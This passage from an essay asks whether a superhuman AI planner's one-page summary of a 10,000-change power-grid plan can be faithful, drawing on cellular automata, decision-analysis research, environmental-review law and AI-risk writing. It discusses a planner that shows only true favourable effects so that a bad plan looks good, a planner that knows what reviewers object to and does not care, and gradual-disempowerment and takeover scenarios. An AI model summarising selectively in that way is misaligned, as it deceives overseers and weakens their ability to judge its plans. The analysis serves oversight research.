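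Albert and Culik's universal automaton with 14 colours gave a better result. They had left part of its rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had squares keep their colour in those cases. This let them describe the automaton with four colours that never change. The description tracks three kinds of lasting structure correctly and ignores everything more complicated that happens between them. So a system capable of any computation can still have a short, accurate and slightly interesting description.

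Rule 184 is easier to relate to ordinary decisions because it is a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each 1 is a car, which moves right if the next space is empty. Grouping the spaces in pairs and recording only how many cars each pair holds gives a three-colour model in which zero is empty road, one is mostly free-flowing traffic and two is a jam. Someone deciding whether to widen the road could use this model to see where jams form and clear, but an ambulance driver couldn't use it to find out what happens to one particular vehicle.

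The details such a model discards can matter a great deal in the original system. Israeli and Goldenfeld ran rule 146 from two starting rows that differed in only one small segment. The difference between the two runs spread without limit, but the three-square summary was the same for both because the change never touched a solid black group. The summary is exact, yet two runs it describes identically can end up different almost everywhere. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the discarded details affect anyone.

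### When small differences last

When no exact summary exists, the usual alternative is a statistical one, which works well when fine details average out. A grid operator can't predict when a particular household will boil a kettle, but can forecast the region's demand for tomorrow to within a few percent because differences between households mostly cancel out.

Chaotic systems are harder because tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. In Heninger's (2023) pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one as wide as the disk. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the general point that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can quickly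 amplify to visible sizes. No amount of intelligence would therefore make the ball predictable.

A pinball machine's owner needs only the average score. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an intermediate case, a chaotic system that can settle into either of two long-term patterns. A summary can identify which pattern the system is in and omit how it moves within that pattern.

An average can mislead when small differences decide which lasting pattern a system falls into. An aluminium smelter can survive a short power cut, but if the power stays off for several hours, the metal freezes in its pots and the plant may never reopen. Suppose the new grid plan makes long cuts rarer overall, but whether one hits the smelter depends on details like which of two lines trips first on a cold night. The town will either keep its main employer or lose it, so a summary that gives only the expected job losses,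 say 30, describes something that will never happen. The summary would have to give the odds of each outcome instead.

Real grids do fail like this. In August 2003, some power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, an alarm system failed to warn the operators, and the disturbance spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A summary of the grid's normal operation would not have identified which trees could contribute to such a failure.

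### The planner can't skip steps either

If a process has no shortcut, the planner doesn't have one either. Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* that this limit applies to "any AIs we create" as well as to people, and he repeats the point about much larger minds in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). So irreducibility is weak support for the claim that a superhuman planner knows things about its plan that it can't convey. Yudkowsky's argument requires the planner to know more than the reviewer, but neither knows the outcome of a process that nobody can predict. The planner can easily state that ignorance in a summary: "We can't say which winter the line will fail, but we expect it about once in forty years."

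The planner might have far more computing power than the authority and might have run the process. Suppose it simulates 20,000 winters under the new plan and finds a serious blackout in 500 of them. The authority couldn't have worked this out by hand, but a summary can still report the number. Because of irreducibility, there may be no short explanation of why it is 500 instead of 50, and without one the authority loses the easiest way to check it.

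The authority could have another computer repeat the runs. Cryptographers can also attach a short proof to a long computation, which lets anyone quickly check that the computer ran the program. The proof wouldn't show that the simulated grid behaves like the real one.

One version of the worry survives this. Wolfram thinks a larger mind could hold many more pockets of reducibility than we can. He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while a neural network may contain millions of internal patterns that act somewhat like concepts, most of which no word describes. A planner could use one of these patterns to foresee something about the grid that engineers can't. But that part of the grid's future would then be predictable, and the obstacle would be that the engineers lack the concept, which they might be able to learn.

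Chaos doesn't remove the planner's advantage, either. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that some systems become unpredictable after a while but argues that an AI system could still outsmart people within those limits. A comment on a forum copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes one way it could do so. A capable system asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on predicting unpredictable things, as good engineers do when they leave a safety margin.

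This is reassuring about the plan's goals, but less so about its side effects. If the authority asked for cheap, reliable power, the planner has reason to pick a plan whose effects on price and reliability are easy to foresee. It has no such reason to pick a plan whose effects on the smelter's town or on river temperatures are easy to foresee, unless someone asked for that too.

### Testing the page about the grid

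Nobody has shown that a power grid is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, and the analogy with automata is loose. The rules of an automaton never change, while people respond to a new grid by moving house or buying batteries. Engineers also don't need the exact agreement that Israeli and Goldenfeld required. A one-page summary that predicts the region's annual outage hours to within 5% would be good enough for most purposes.

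The authority can still use their condition as a test. It could run the detailed model through a winter for one district small enough to simulate in full, then reduce the result to the quantities on the page, such as cost, peak load and hours of outage. Next, it could start from only those quantities, apply the simple relationships the page relies on, and see whether they predict the same winter. If the two results diverge over the winter, the page is leaving out something that affects the quantities it tracks. The test would be weaker for failures that involve several districts at once.

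Passing the test would show only that the page is right about the quantities it tracks. The three-square summary of rule 146 passes perfectly, but you can't use it to work out whether a given square is black. A page about total outage hours could also pass even if the same few villages had most of the outages, so the authority has to decide beforehand whether the page should report outages by village.

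## Do most consequential decisions come down to a few tradeoffs?

Choosing what the page should report is much easier if the reviewers care about only a few things. The grid authority wants to know what power will cost, how often it will fail, and who will have to live beside the new lines. A page that covers these accurately can leave out the rest of the plan, however complicated it is. This is probably the best argument that a short summary can be faithful, and much of the evidence for it is decades old.

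### Scoring options on a few objectives

Decision analysis is a set of mathematical methods for making hard choices. Howard Raiffa and Ralph Keeney set out its best-known method in a book that they first circulated as a working paper, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975). The decision maker lists their objectives, picks a way to measure each one, and gives every option a score from 0 (the worst result under consideration) to 1 (the best). Each objective gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, an option's overall value is

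U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is its score on the first objective, and so on. The weights come from questions about tradeoffs. Asking the authority how important reliability is wouldn't help much, since everybody thinks it is important. A better question is how much more households should pay to cut outages from ten hours a year to two.

Suppose the authority cares about three things and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

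| | Yearly cost per household | Yearly hours of outage | New lines across farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range considered, worst to best | $1,200 to $1,000 | 10 to 2 | 60 km to none |
| Present grid | $1,200 (score 0) | 10 (score 0) | none (score 1) |
| Planner's proposal | $1,050 (score 0.75) | 4 (score 0.75) | 30 km (score 0.5) |

The present grid scores 0.2 overall and the proposal scores 0.7. The proposal wins unless farmland counts for more than 60% of the total, so the council members don't have to agree on exact weights. They also don't have to understand individual transformer settings, because the cost figure already adds up 10,000 small savings and expenses. The table's length depends on how many kinds of thing the authority cares about, not on the number of changes.

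Real decisions can come down to a few tradeoffs. In the early 1970s Keeney and Richard de Neufville helped the Mexican government compare ways of developing Mexico City's airports. They used six measures: cost, capacity, travel time to the airport, deaths and injuries in a crash, people displaced, and people exposed to loud noise.

Simple addition fails when the objectives interact. Imagine a district with two supply lines, where losing either one is a nuisance and losing both is a disaster. Decision analysts handle this with an extra term:

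U = 0.9u₁ + 0.9u₂ − 0.8u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are each 1 if the corresponding line survives and 0 if it doesn't. U is 1 if both lines survive, 0.9 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A reader who sees the two losses listed separately, each as a minor drop of 0.1, would put the total harm at 0.2, when it is 1.

### Crude formulas against expert judges

The exact weights often matter less than people expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence of this. In one study, Dawes examined what would have predicted the ratings that 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon later received from their teachers. He measured success by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

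The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students. He then tried a regression, a formula whose weights come from fitting past data. It used each student's entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and college's selectivity, and its correlation was 0.38 on students it hadn't been fitted to. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48.

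Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried choosing the weights at random. They made sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, so that better grades always helped a student. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five prediction tasks. On average the random formulas did at least as well as the typical human judge in all five, and equal weights did better than either.

This is because different weightings of the same facts mostly agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. So the planner doesn't have to know the authority's exact priorities to write a summary, and modest errors in the sizes it reports may do little harm.

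The most famous of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they make love minus how often they argue. In one set of data, 28 of 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that if couples count first and rate their happiness afterwards, the count may change the rating. One woman decided to get divorced after seeing her totals. Similarly, council members who read the same three numbers on every summary might come to treat those numbers as everything that matters.

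Dawes also makes clear that the formulas depend on people to choose what to measure. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and rated the overall severity of the case. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the recorded features did. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look at and bad at combining the information. A summary with rough numbers can therefore work well if someone has picked the right things to measure, but these studies don't show how a reviewer could guard against a missing variable.

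### Rules that use one reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested even simpler rules. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes one called Take The Best, which predicts which of two things ranks higher on some measure. It checks yes-or-no cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. A cue's reliability is how often it gave the right answer in past cases where it told the two options apart. As soon as one option has a cue and the other doesn't, the rule picks the one that has it and ignores the remaining cues.

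One task was to predict which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness. The best cue was rent control, which was right 90% of the time. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago didn't, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. New York also had rent control, so the rule picks it over Chicago too, but that prediction is wrong. Los Angeles and New York matched on the first five cues, so the rule has to use the sixth, which is about public housing, to choose between them.

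The researchers then ran a contest on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The problems had between 11 and 395 items and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from half of the items in a problem and made predictions about the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

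| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights (adding up the cues) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that differs | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best but lost its advantage on new data, because some of what it had learned was noise. Ignoring two-thirds of the information did not reduce accuracy. The result is impressive, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about summaries. Guessing would be right half the time, so 71% is far from certainty. In the homelessness problem, at least, the researchers had also converted the numerical cues to yes or no by splitting them at the median, which discards detail that a regression could have used.

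The rule also does well partly because data are scarce. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that adding up all the cues becomes more accurate as more cues become available, and would make no mistakes with every possible cue. A superhuman planner may be much closer to that situation than a psychologist with data on 50 cities. It might be able to estimate hundreds of small effects well, and ignoring them would then make its decisions meaningfully worse.

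### Why distant effects might be few

John Wentworth gives a reason to expect short descriptions of the physical world to capture much of what matters. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same short descriptions (*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth, 2021). He argues that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

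A power grid is a good example. As long as nothing breaks, changes to the authority's 10,000 settings affect a neighbouring region almost entirely through the power that flows along the lines between the two regions, and through the voltage and frequency there. The neighbouring region can therefore rely on a few numbers for each line without knowing which settings have changed.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem explains why this might be common. When information passes through a long chain of systems, anything that gets a little blurred at each step eventually disappears, leaving only what every step passes on perfectly. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's work, gives a formal proof of the theorem, but it is critical of the programme's progress and of its usefulness for AI safety.

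*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two agents can translate each other's concepts. Roughly, a quantity qualifies if you can learn it from any of several parts of the world, and if, once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. The frequency of the electricity supply comes close. You can measure it at any socket, and once you know it, the reading from one socket doesn't help you predict the reading from another. Where such a quantity exists, the planner and the authority could in principle share a word for it, though they would still have to work out which word means what.

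The natural abstraction hypothesis helps less with review than it first appears to. A substation's noise has no effect on the next region, but it matters to the people who live beside it. Short descriptions of many places can also add up to a long one, since five numbers for each of 500 towns makes 2,500 numbers. And some small details do have distant effects, such as which line trips first on the night the smelter loses power. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* also doubts that minds will agree on the descriptions, because languages, cultures and academic fields already divide up the world differently, even though human brains are nearly identical.

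### When the top three are enough

Whether a few tradeoffs settle a decision depends on how concentrated the plan's effects are. Suppose a plan has ten effects, each weighted by how strongly it should push the reviewer towards approving or rejecting the plan. If each weighs half as much as the one before it (512, 256, 128, and so on down to 1), the top three make up 896 of the total 1,023, or about 88%. The first outweighs the other nine combined, 512 to 511, so a page that reports the top three will always point to the right verdict, whichever way the other seven push.

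Now suppose that all ten considerations weigh the same. Any three then make up 30% of the total weight. A one-page summary could accurately list three benefits and leave out seven equally large harms.

If each of the ten effects is as likely to be good as bad, and the reviewer sees three at random and goes with the majority, they get the wrong verdict about 19% of the time. In another 25% of cases, the ten effects cancel out exactly. The risk is much greater if the planner chooses which three to show. About 85% of plans that are bad overall have at least three good effects, so the planner could make those plans look entirely good without saying anything false.

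In intermediate cases, the share of the total that comes from the largest effects depends on how many effects there are. Suppose the second-largest effect is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, the fourth a quarter, and so on. With ten effects, the top three make up 63% of the total. With 10,000 effects, the top three make up only 19%, and the top fifty, about as many as would fit on a page at ten words each, make up 46%. If each effect were instead half the size of the one before it, the top three would still make up 88%. So even when the first few effects shrink quickly, most of the total can come from effects further down the list, where many small harms can add up to a large one.

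There isn't much evidence about which pattern is typical. Gigerenzer and colleagues prove that when each cue weighs more than all the later ones combined, no weighted sum of the cues can predict better than Take The Best. They found that pattern in only 4 of their 20 problems. The cues were used for prediction, and the effects of plans may be distributed differently. Still, a reviewer probably shouldn't assume that one consideration outweighs everything else.

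The authority can reduce the problem by choosing broad headings. Ten thousand small harms, added up under one heading, can easily rank among the top three. This works for any harm that has a heading and a unit, as long as someone adds up the total.

### Ten thousand changes and a bag of peanuts

In March 2011, users of the forum LessWrong played *The Friendly AI Game*, in which some proposed goals for a superhuman AI system and others explained how each one could go horribly wrong. A user called Alexandros proposed that the system should do nothing its designer wouldn't approve of. It would contain a simulated copy of the designer and submit every plan to that copy first. An anonymous commenter objected that the system might plan ten thousand tiny changes that are harmless individually but disastrous together. To get approval, it would have to reduce the consequences to a few essentials that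 a human can follow, so it would have to identify the details that matter morally. The commenter thought a system that could do that wouldn't need any oversight, and Alexandros had no answer to this.

Another user, ArisKatsaris, did. A mechanic who offers to fix a car for $200 knows that the customer cares about the price, but not whether this customer would rather have the car or the money. A waitress might mention that the chocolate ice cream contains crushed peanuts. One customer will wonder why she bothered, and another will say they have an allergy. She can mention the peanuts without knowing which kind of customer she is serving, because she knows that some customers would care.

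This reply is right about the logic. To decide what to mention, the planner needs to know which facts could change the verdict of a reviewer with reasonable values. Making the decision would require knowing this reviewer's values and how they trade off, which is much harder. Even the authority's own members may disagree about that.

The commenter also confuses knowing what matters with caring about it. A planner could know which details the authority would object to and not care about avoiding them. Such a planner would need more oversight than one that didn't know, and nobody should trust its summaries.

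But the waitress has an easy job, because the ice cream has perhaps a dozen ingredients and she can quickly mention a doubtful one. A planner with 10,000 changes can't list everything that somebody might object to, because the list would be far too long to read. It has to rank the items, which requires some idea of how much people care about each one. If the results about crude formulas apply here, though, a rough idea may be enough.

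Dawes describes a case in which people split the work this way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead got the policymakers to say what they cared about, which was three things: how well a bullet stops someone from shooting back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then scored each bullet on those three.

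The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping attackers and less likely to cause serious injury than the one the police were using. The city council and everyone else involved accepted it. Only eight of the bullets were worth considering, because each of the others had a rival that was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one. So any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. The experts could do their work without knowing how much the council valued a bystander's safety compared with an officer's, and the council didn't have to learn any ballistics.

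### Choices nobody has made before

In almost all the decision studies, someone had already worked out what to measure. The Denver council knew what bullets do to people, the doctors examining biopsies looked for features that pathologists already considered important, and Gigerenzer's cities came with a list of six plausible causes of homelessness. People can also adjust their rules when they get feedback. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, and feedback gradually moved them towards relying on one cue or weighing several, depending on which worked. An authority that redesigns its grid once in a generation won't get such repeated feedback.

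Reviewers can't simply make the list themselves, either. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people facing important decisions to write down their objectives. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The same thing happened when a high-tech firm was making a strategic decision. If a council drew up its own headings for the grid plan, we should expect it to miss a lot of what its members care about.

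Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of equal quality, when they were given the names of general categories to think about. Telling them that important objectives were missing and challenging them to do better also worked. The authority could easily do both, and could borrow categories from other regions that have rebuilt their grids. This would probably produce a decent list for the parts of the plan that resemble earlier projects, such as new lines, bills and maintenance.

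But the participants in these studies could recognise a missing objective once it came up. That is harder when the objective concerns a kind of consequence nobody has seen before. An official in 1930 who scored refrigerants by price, efficiency, toxicity and fire risk would have rated chlorofluorocarbons highly, and no weighting of those four criteria would have accounted for damage to the ozone layer.

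## Which effects do honest summaries tend to leave out?

An honest planner with room for fifty items might assess its 10,000 changes one at a time and report the fifty with the largest effects. Careful human writers often use a similar method, but it leaves out any harm that is large in total and small in each change.

Diffuse effects are harms or benefits spread so thinly over people, places or time that no single part seems worth reporting. Cumulative effects build up through small steps, often over many years or across decisions by different people. Systemic effects are changes in how an institution or a market works, such as a utility losing the staff who know how to run its grid. Many effects are more than one of these.

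### One cent, 10,000 times

Suppose each change in the grid plan makes the voltage slightly less steady, so that fridges and heaters wear out a little sooner. If each change costs each of the region's million people one cent, it costs $10,000 in total. A planner that reports only effects above $1 million would report none of these effects. Together, the plan's 10,000 changes cost $100 million, or $100 a person, and none of that appears in the electricity bills that the authority is watching.

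Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. With 10,000 changes, a $1 million threshold could leave up to $10 billion in costs unreported. To guarantee that the unreported total stays below $1 million, the planner would have to list every change that costs $100 or more, which here means all 10,000.

Small effects add up because a plan tends to push the ones nobody is measuring in one direction. A planner searching for cheaper power will accept a cent of extra wear whenever that saves more than a cent on the bill. If wear doesn't count in its score, it has no reason to accept a higher bill to reduce wear. If each change were equally likely to cost or save a person one cent, the net effect on each person would typically be around $1 instead of $100.

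Small risks add up too. Suppose a plan makes 10,000 changes, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure, which most writers would consider too unlikely to mention. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one serious failure is about 63%. If the risks aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000, if all the changes would fail together in the same rare conditions, to 100%, if exactly one of them is bound to fail and nobody knows which. So even a reviewer who read all 10,000 risks couldn't work out the total from the list.

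Summaries can miss cumulative effects because each one compares a plan only with the current situation, which already includes the effects of earlier plans. Suppose a grid authority has 15% more generating capacity than it needs at peak demand, as a reserve for cold evenings and breakdowns, and each year the planner submits a new plan that cuts this margin by half a percentage point. If the summaries mention only changes of a full point or more, the authority never learns of the cuts, and after twenty years the margin is 5%.

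A systemic effect may not belong to any item on the list. Once the planner sets the schedules, young engineers have little reason to learn scheduling, and in fifteen years the authority may have nobody who can run the grid without the planner or tell a bad schedule from a good one. No single switch setting causes a measurable part of that loss, so the planner could rank its changes perfectly and still leave it out. The Friendly AI Game's dilemma, in which ten thousand individually harmless changes are disastrous together, covers only part of the problem, because some of the harm comes from relying on the planner at all.

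### The trains to Ithaca

Small choices can add up to a result nobody wanted, even when people make every choice themselves. *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) gives the example of the passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. The railway was the only reliable way in or out in the worst winter weather. On most days people preferred to drive or fly, so fares didn't cover the cost of the trains, and the railway stopped running them. Travellers might gladly have paid a little to keep the service for bad days, but nobody offered them that choice.

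Kahn also stated the point generally, in a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X, it doesn't follow that the same people "would have voted for that outcome".

Kahn's travellers knew everything relevant about their own trips. An accurate summary of any one trip wouldn't have mentioned the railway's closure, because one ticket made no difference to it. In 1982 the biologist William Odum borrowed Kahn's phrase, "the tyranny of small decisions", to describe environmental decline. Officials have tried hardest to address the problem through environmental law.

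### Half a century of environmental review

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. The agency can still approve the project, whatever effects it describes. According to guidelines from the same year, the effects of many decisions can be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable".

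From 1978, regulations required agencies to consider a project's effects when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. Solomon, Supulski and colleagues (2016) quote the full definition, which refers to "individually minor but collectively significant actions". A similar rule would have exposed the shrinking margin in the grid example, because each summary would have had to count the earlier cuts.

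In practice agencies often didn't assess cumulative effects. The Clinton White House's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a chapter of official guidance from 1997, reports that in a typical year agencies wrote about 45,000 short assessments and only 450 full statements. Agencies use a short assessment mainly to decide whether a project's own effects are significant enough to need more study. The guidance acknowledges that judging projects one at a time in this way tends to understate cumulative effects.

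The guidance also cites a study by McCold and Holman of 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions, so only about a fifth of the 89 gave any evidence on the subject. The sample is small and old, and it excludes full statements, which are usually more rigorous. But full statements could also leave out effects. State officials complained about a highway statement that omitted the development the new road would attract, which would have exceeded the state's planning limits by 100%.

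Officials had understandable reasons for leaving out cumulative effects. No method for adding them up had won general acceptance, and officials paid more attention to direct effects partly because those were more certain. It was also often unclear who was responsible for assessing cumulative effects. More than 400 federal, state and local agencies may make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

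### The railway in Utah

The duty has since shrunk. Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records that a 2022 rule restored the definition of cumulative impacts after changes in 2020, but that the White House Council on Environmental Quality revoked all of its regulations under the Act in February 2025 and finalized the revocation in January 2026. Between those two dates, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah.

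The federal board that licenses railways had produced an environmental review of about 3,600 pages, including appendices. In it, the board noted that the railway would lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse those effects. A lower court ruled that it should have. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8 to 0. The majority held that an agency needn't study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that judges should accept any reasonable "manageable line" the agency draws. Effects of the railway itself can still count even if they occur later or far away, such as pollution that drifts downwind.

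Trinity Consultants' *With Latest NEPA Guidance, CEQ Settles into Role as Agency Advisor* classes these separate projects under what the old regulations called cumulative effects. The council's new guidance, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), lets agencies study such effects if they think it would help them decide. The Interior Department no longer requires its staff to analyse cumulative impacts, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

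The Court did this partly because it thought increasingly long reviews had delayed or killed many projects, including wind and solar farms. A 2023 law already limits the statement to 150 pages. An official with 3,600 pages to read isn't necessarily better informed than one with 150.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three of the eight justices, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the board had no legal power to refuse a railway because of what other people would do with the oil, so a fuller study couldn't have changed its decision. By the test for a faithful summary, the review therefore left out nothing the board needed to know about the oil.

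But the board had also estimated that the extra oil could cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Sotomayor pointed out that Sweden and Ireland each produce about 0.1%. Either percentage looks tiny in a summary, but a thousand decisions of that size would account for 40% to 100% of the world's emissions. Each official could receive a faithful summary of their own decision without anyone being responsible for the total.

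### When every local report is good

Christiano warned of a similar drift in *What failure looks like* (2019), based on the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. Learning to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her is much harder. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

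In Christiano's scenario, companies, police forces and governments give powerful AI systems measurable goals. This goes well for a while, but then the measures diverge from the real goals, and laws increasingly appear to solve problems without solving them. People fix the measures at first, but the fixes eventually become too complicated for humans to reason about. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

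Christiano describes what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want, so his scenario doesn't involve honest planners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even systems that do what they are told could lead to a similar outcome. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes already tend to depend less on their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, that dependence would weaken everywhere.

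Honest summaries tend to leave out effects that build up across many decisions without anyone planning them. A firm replaces its buyers with an AI system because its competitors have, and a minister asks an AI system what a law means because it answers faster than the lawyers. Each choice is reasonable, and an honest summary would describe lower costs and quicker answers. A summary of the firm's decision wouldn't mention people losing influence over the economy, because one firm's share of that loss is close to nothing.

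*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises serious objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that people will still own the companies and receive the income, so the likelier result is that a few people end up with most of the power. It also questions why the heads of leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since there are few of them to coordinate and truthful AI systems would warn them. Because the change is gradual, people could understand and respond to it as it began. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

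Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. People organise, strike and pass laws, and they react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has already done. Jedlička thinks a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition would have little historical precedent. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to wear it down.

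These objections seem strong against the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but they are weaker as a defense of summaries. Truthful AI systems would help most if someone asked them about the combined effect of many decisions, whereas a firm deciding whether to automate its purchasing will mostly ask about purchasing. Even if warned, the firm would probably go ahead, since holding back alone would cost it money and change almost nothing. An extreme concentration of power is also a systemic effect, and summaries of the decisions that led to it would leave it out just as easily.

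Gradual change gives people time to respond only if someone is watching it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects very few humans to understand the most important domains. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version of the scenario, more convincing than its author expected, in which most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks.

### One planner, forty authorities

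When one AI system advises many people, an honest summary for each of them can also leave out the combined effect of their following the same advice. Suppose forty neighbouring regions use the same planner, and it advises each of them to close an old power station and import up to 500 megawatts on cold evenings. They would all import from the same foreign suppliers, which have 5,000 megawatts to spare in total. The planner can truthfully tell each region in its summary that the spare supply is ten times what that region would need. But cold weather usually covers a large area, so on the same evening the forty regions could together need 20,000 megawatts, four times what is available.

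Human consultants could make this mistake too, but forty consultancies would probably give somewhat different advice, and some regions would end up buying batteries or keeping the old station. Copies of the same AI system will tend to give the same answer to the same problem, and the copy working for one region may have no information about the other thirty-nine. Navigation apps have already caused a small version of this. A side street is a good shortcut for one driver, but the apps sent so many people through Leonia, New Jersey, that in 2018 the town closed its side streets to outside drivers at rush hour.

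In the import example, each authority would want to know about the others because its own region would lose power, so telling them would do much to solve the problem. The problem is harder to solve when nearly all of the harm falls on other people. If the planner advises every region to stop training apprentices and hire experienced engineers instead, the country will eventually run short of engineers. But one region's apprentices hardly affect the national supply, so each authority might accept the advice even if it knew the combined effect. The forty authorities would have to decide together, and improving their separate summaries would not make them do so.

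Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who make the decisions in name but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. If many parliaments consulted the same system, their laws could drift in the same direction without any legislator noticing.

Using one system does have an advantage, because the company that runs it handles all forty requests and could add them up, which no single consultancy could do. But the company would need permission to combine its clients' confidential plans, and seeing every region's energy plans would give it a great deal of power.

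### Totals, sets of plans and slow variables

The simplest remedy is to report totals under broad headings, as in the decision analysts' scoring tables. The totals would show the $100 million of appliance wear if someone had thought to include wear as a heading. They could also show the 63% chance of a serious failure, but the planner would have to estimate the risk of the whole plan, because it can't simply add up risks that may depend on one another.

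The planner should also report who bears each total, since an average of $100 a person could mean $10,000 for one person in a hundred. But totals for a single plan would not reveal the shrinking margin, because each year's total is only half a point.

To catch that, the authority would have to review several plans together, such as ten years of its own plans or this year's plans from all forty regions. The 2023 law already allows American agencies to do something like this, by relying on one review of a whole programme for five years before they have to check it again. The 1997 guidance recommends starting with what might be harmed, such as a trout fishery, and asking how much more harm it can withstand from all sources.

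The authority could do the same with its spare capacity by setting a floor of 10% and requiring every plan to include how much is left above it. When the margin is 11%, a cut of half a point uses up half of what remains above the floor, which sounds much more serious than half a point out of 15.

Joint review would catch most cumulative effects and clashes like the one over imports. It works only if somebody has authority over all the plans, and with 400 agencies around one delta, nobody does. It also takes time, one of the Supreme Court's main complaints. Joint review could still miss systemic effects if none of the plans mentions the institutions that are changing.

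For systemic effects, the best option is probably a fixed checklist of slow variables, which are important quantities that change too gradually for any one plan to seem responsible. The planner would report every variable each time, even when its plan appeared not to affect them. For the grid, the list might include the spare capacity, the number of engineers who could run the system without the planner, and the share of equipment from a single supplier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures for whole countries, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. Each entry should give the current level and its history, since the effect of a single plan would usually round to zero.

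A list like this takes up just a few lines, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. It is also open to the problem Christiano describes, in which people improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. An authority that wanted to report plenty of qualified engineers could make the qualification easier. It would be harder to fake a yearly exercise in which the engineers run one district for a week with the planner switched off.

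## What do game engines and machine-found proofs show about explaining superhuman results?

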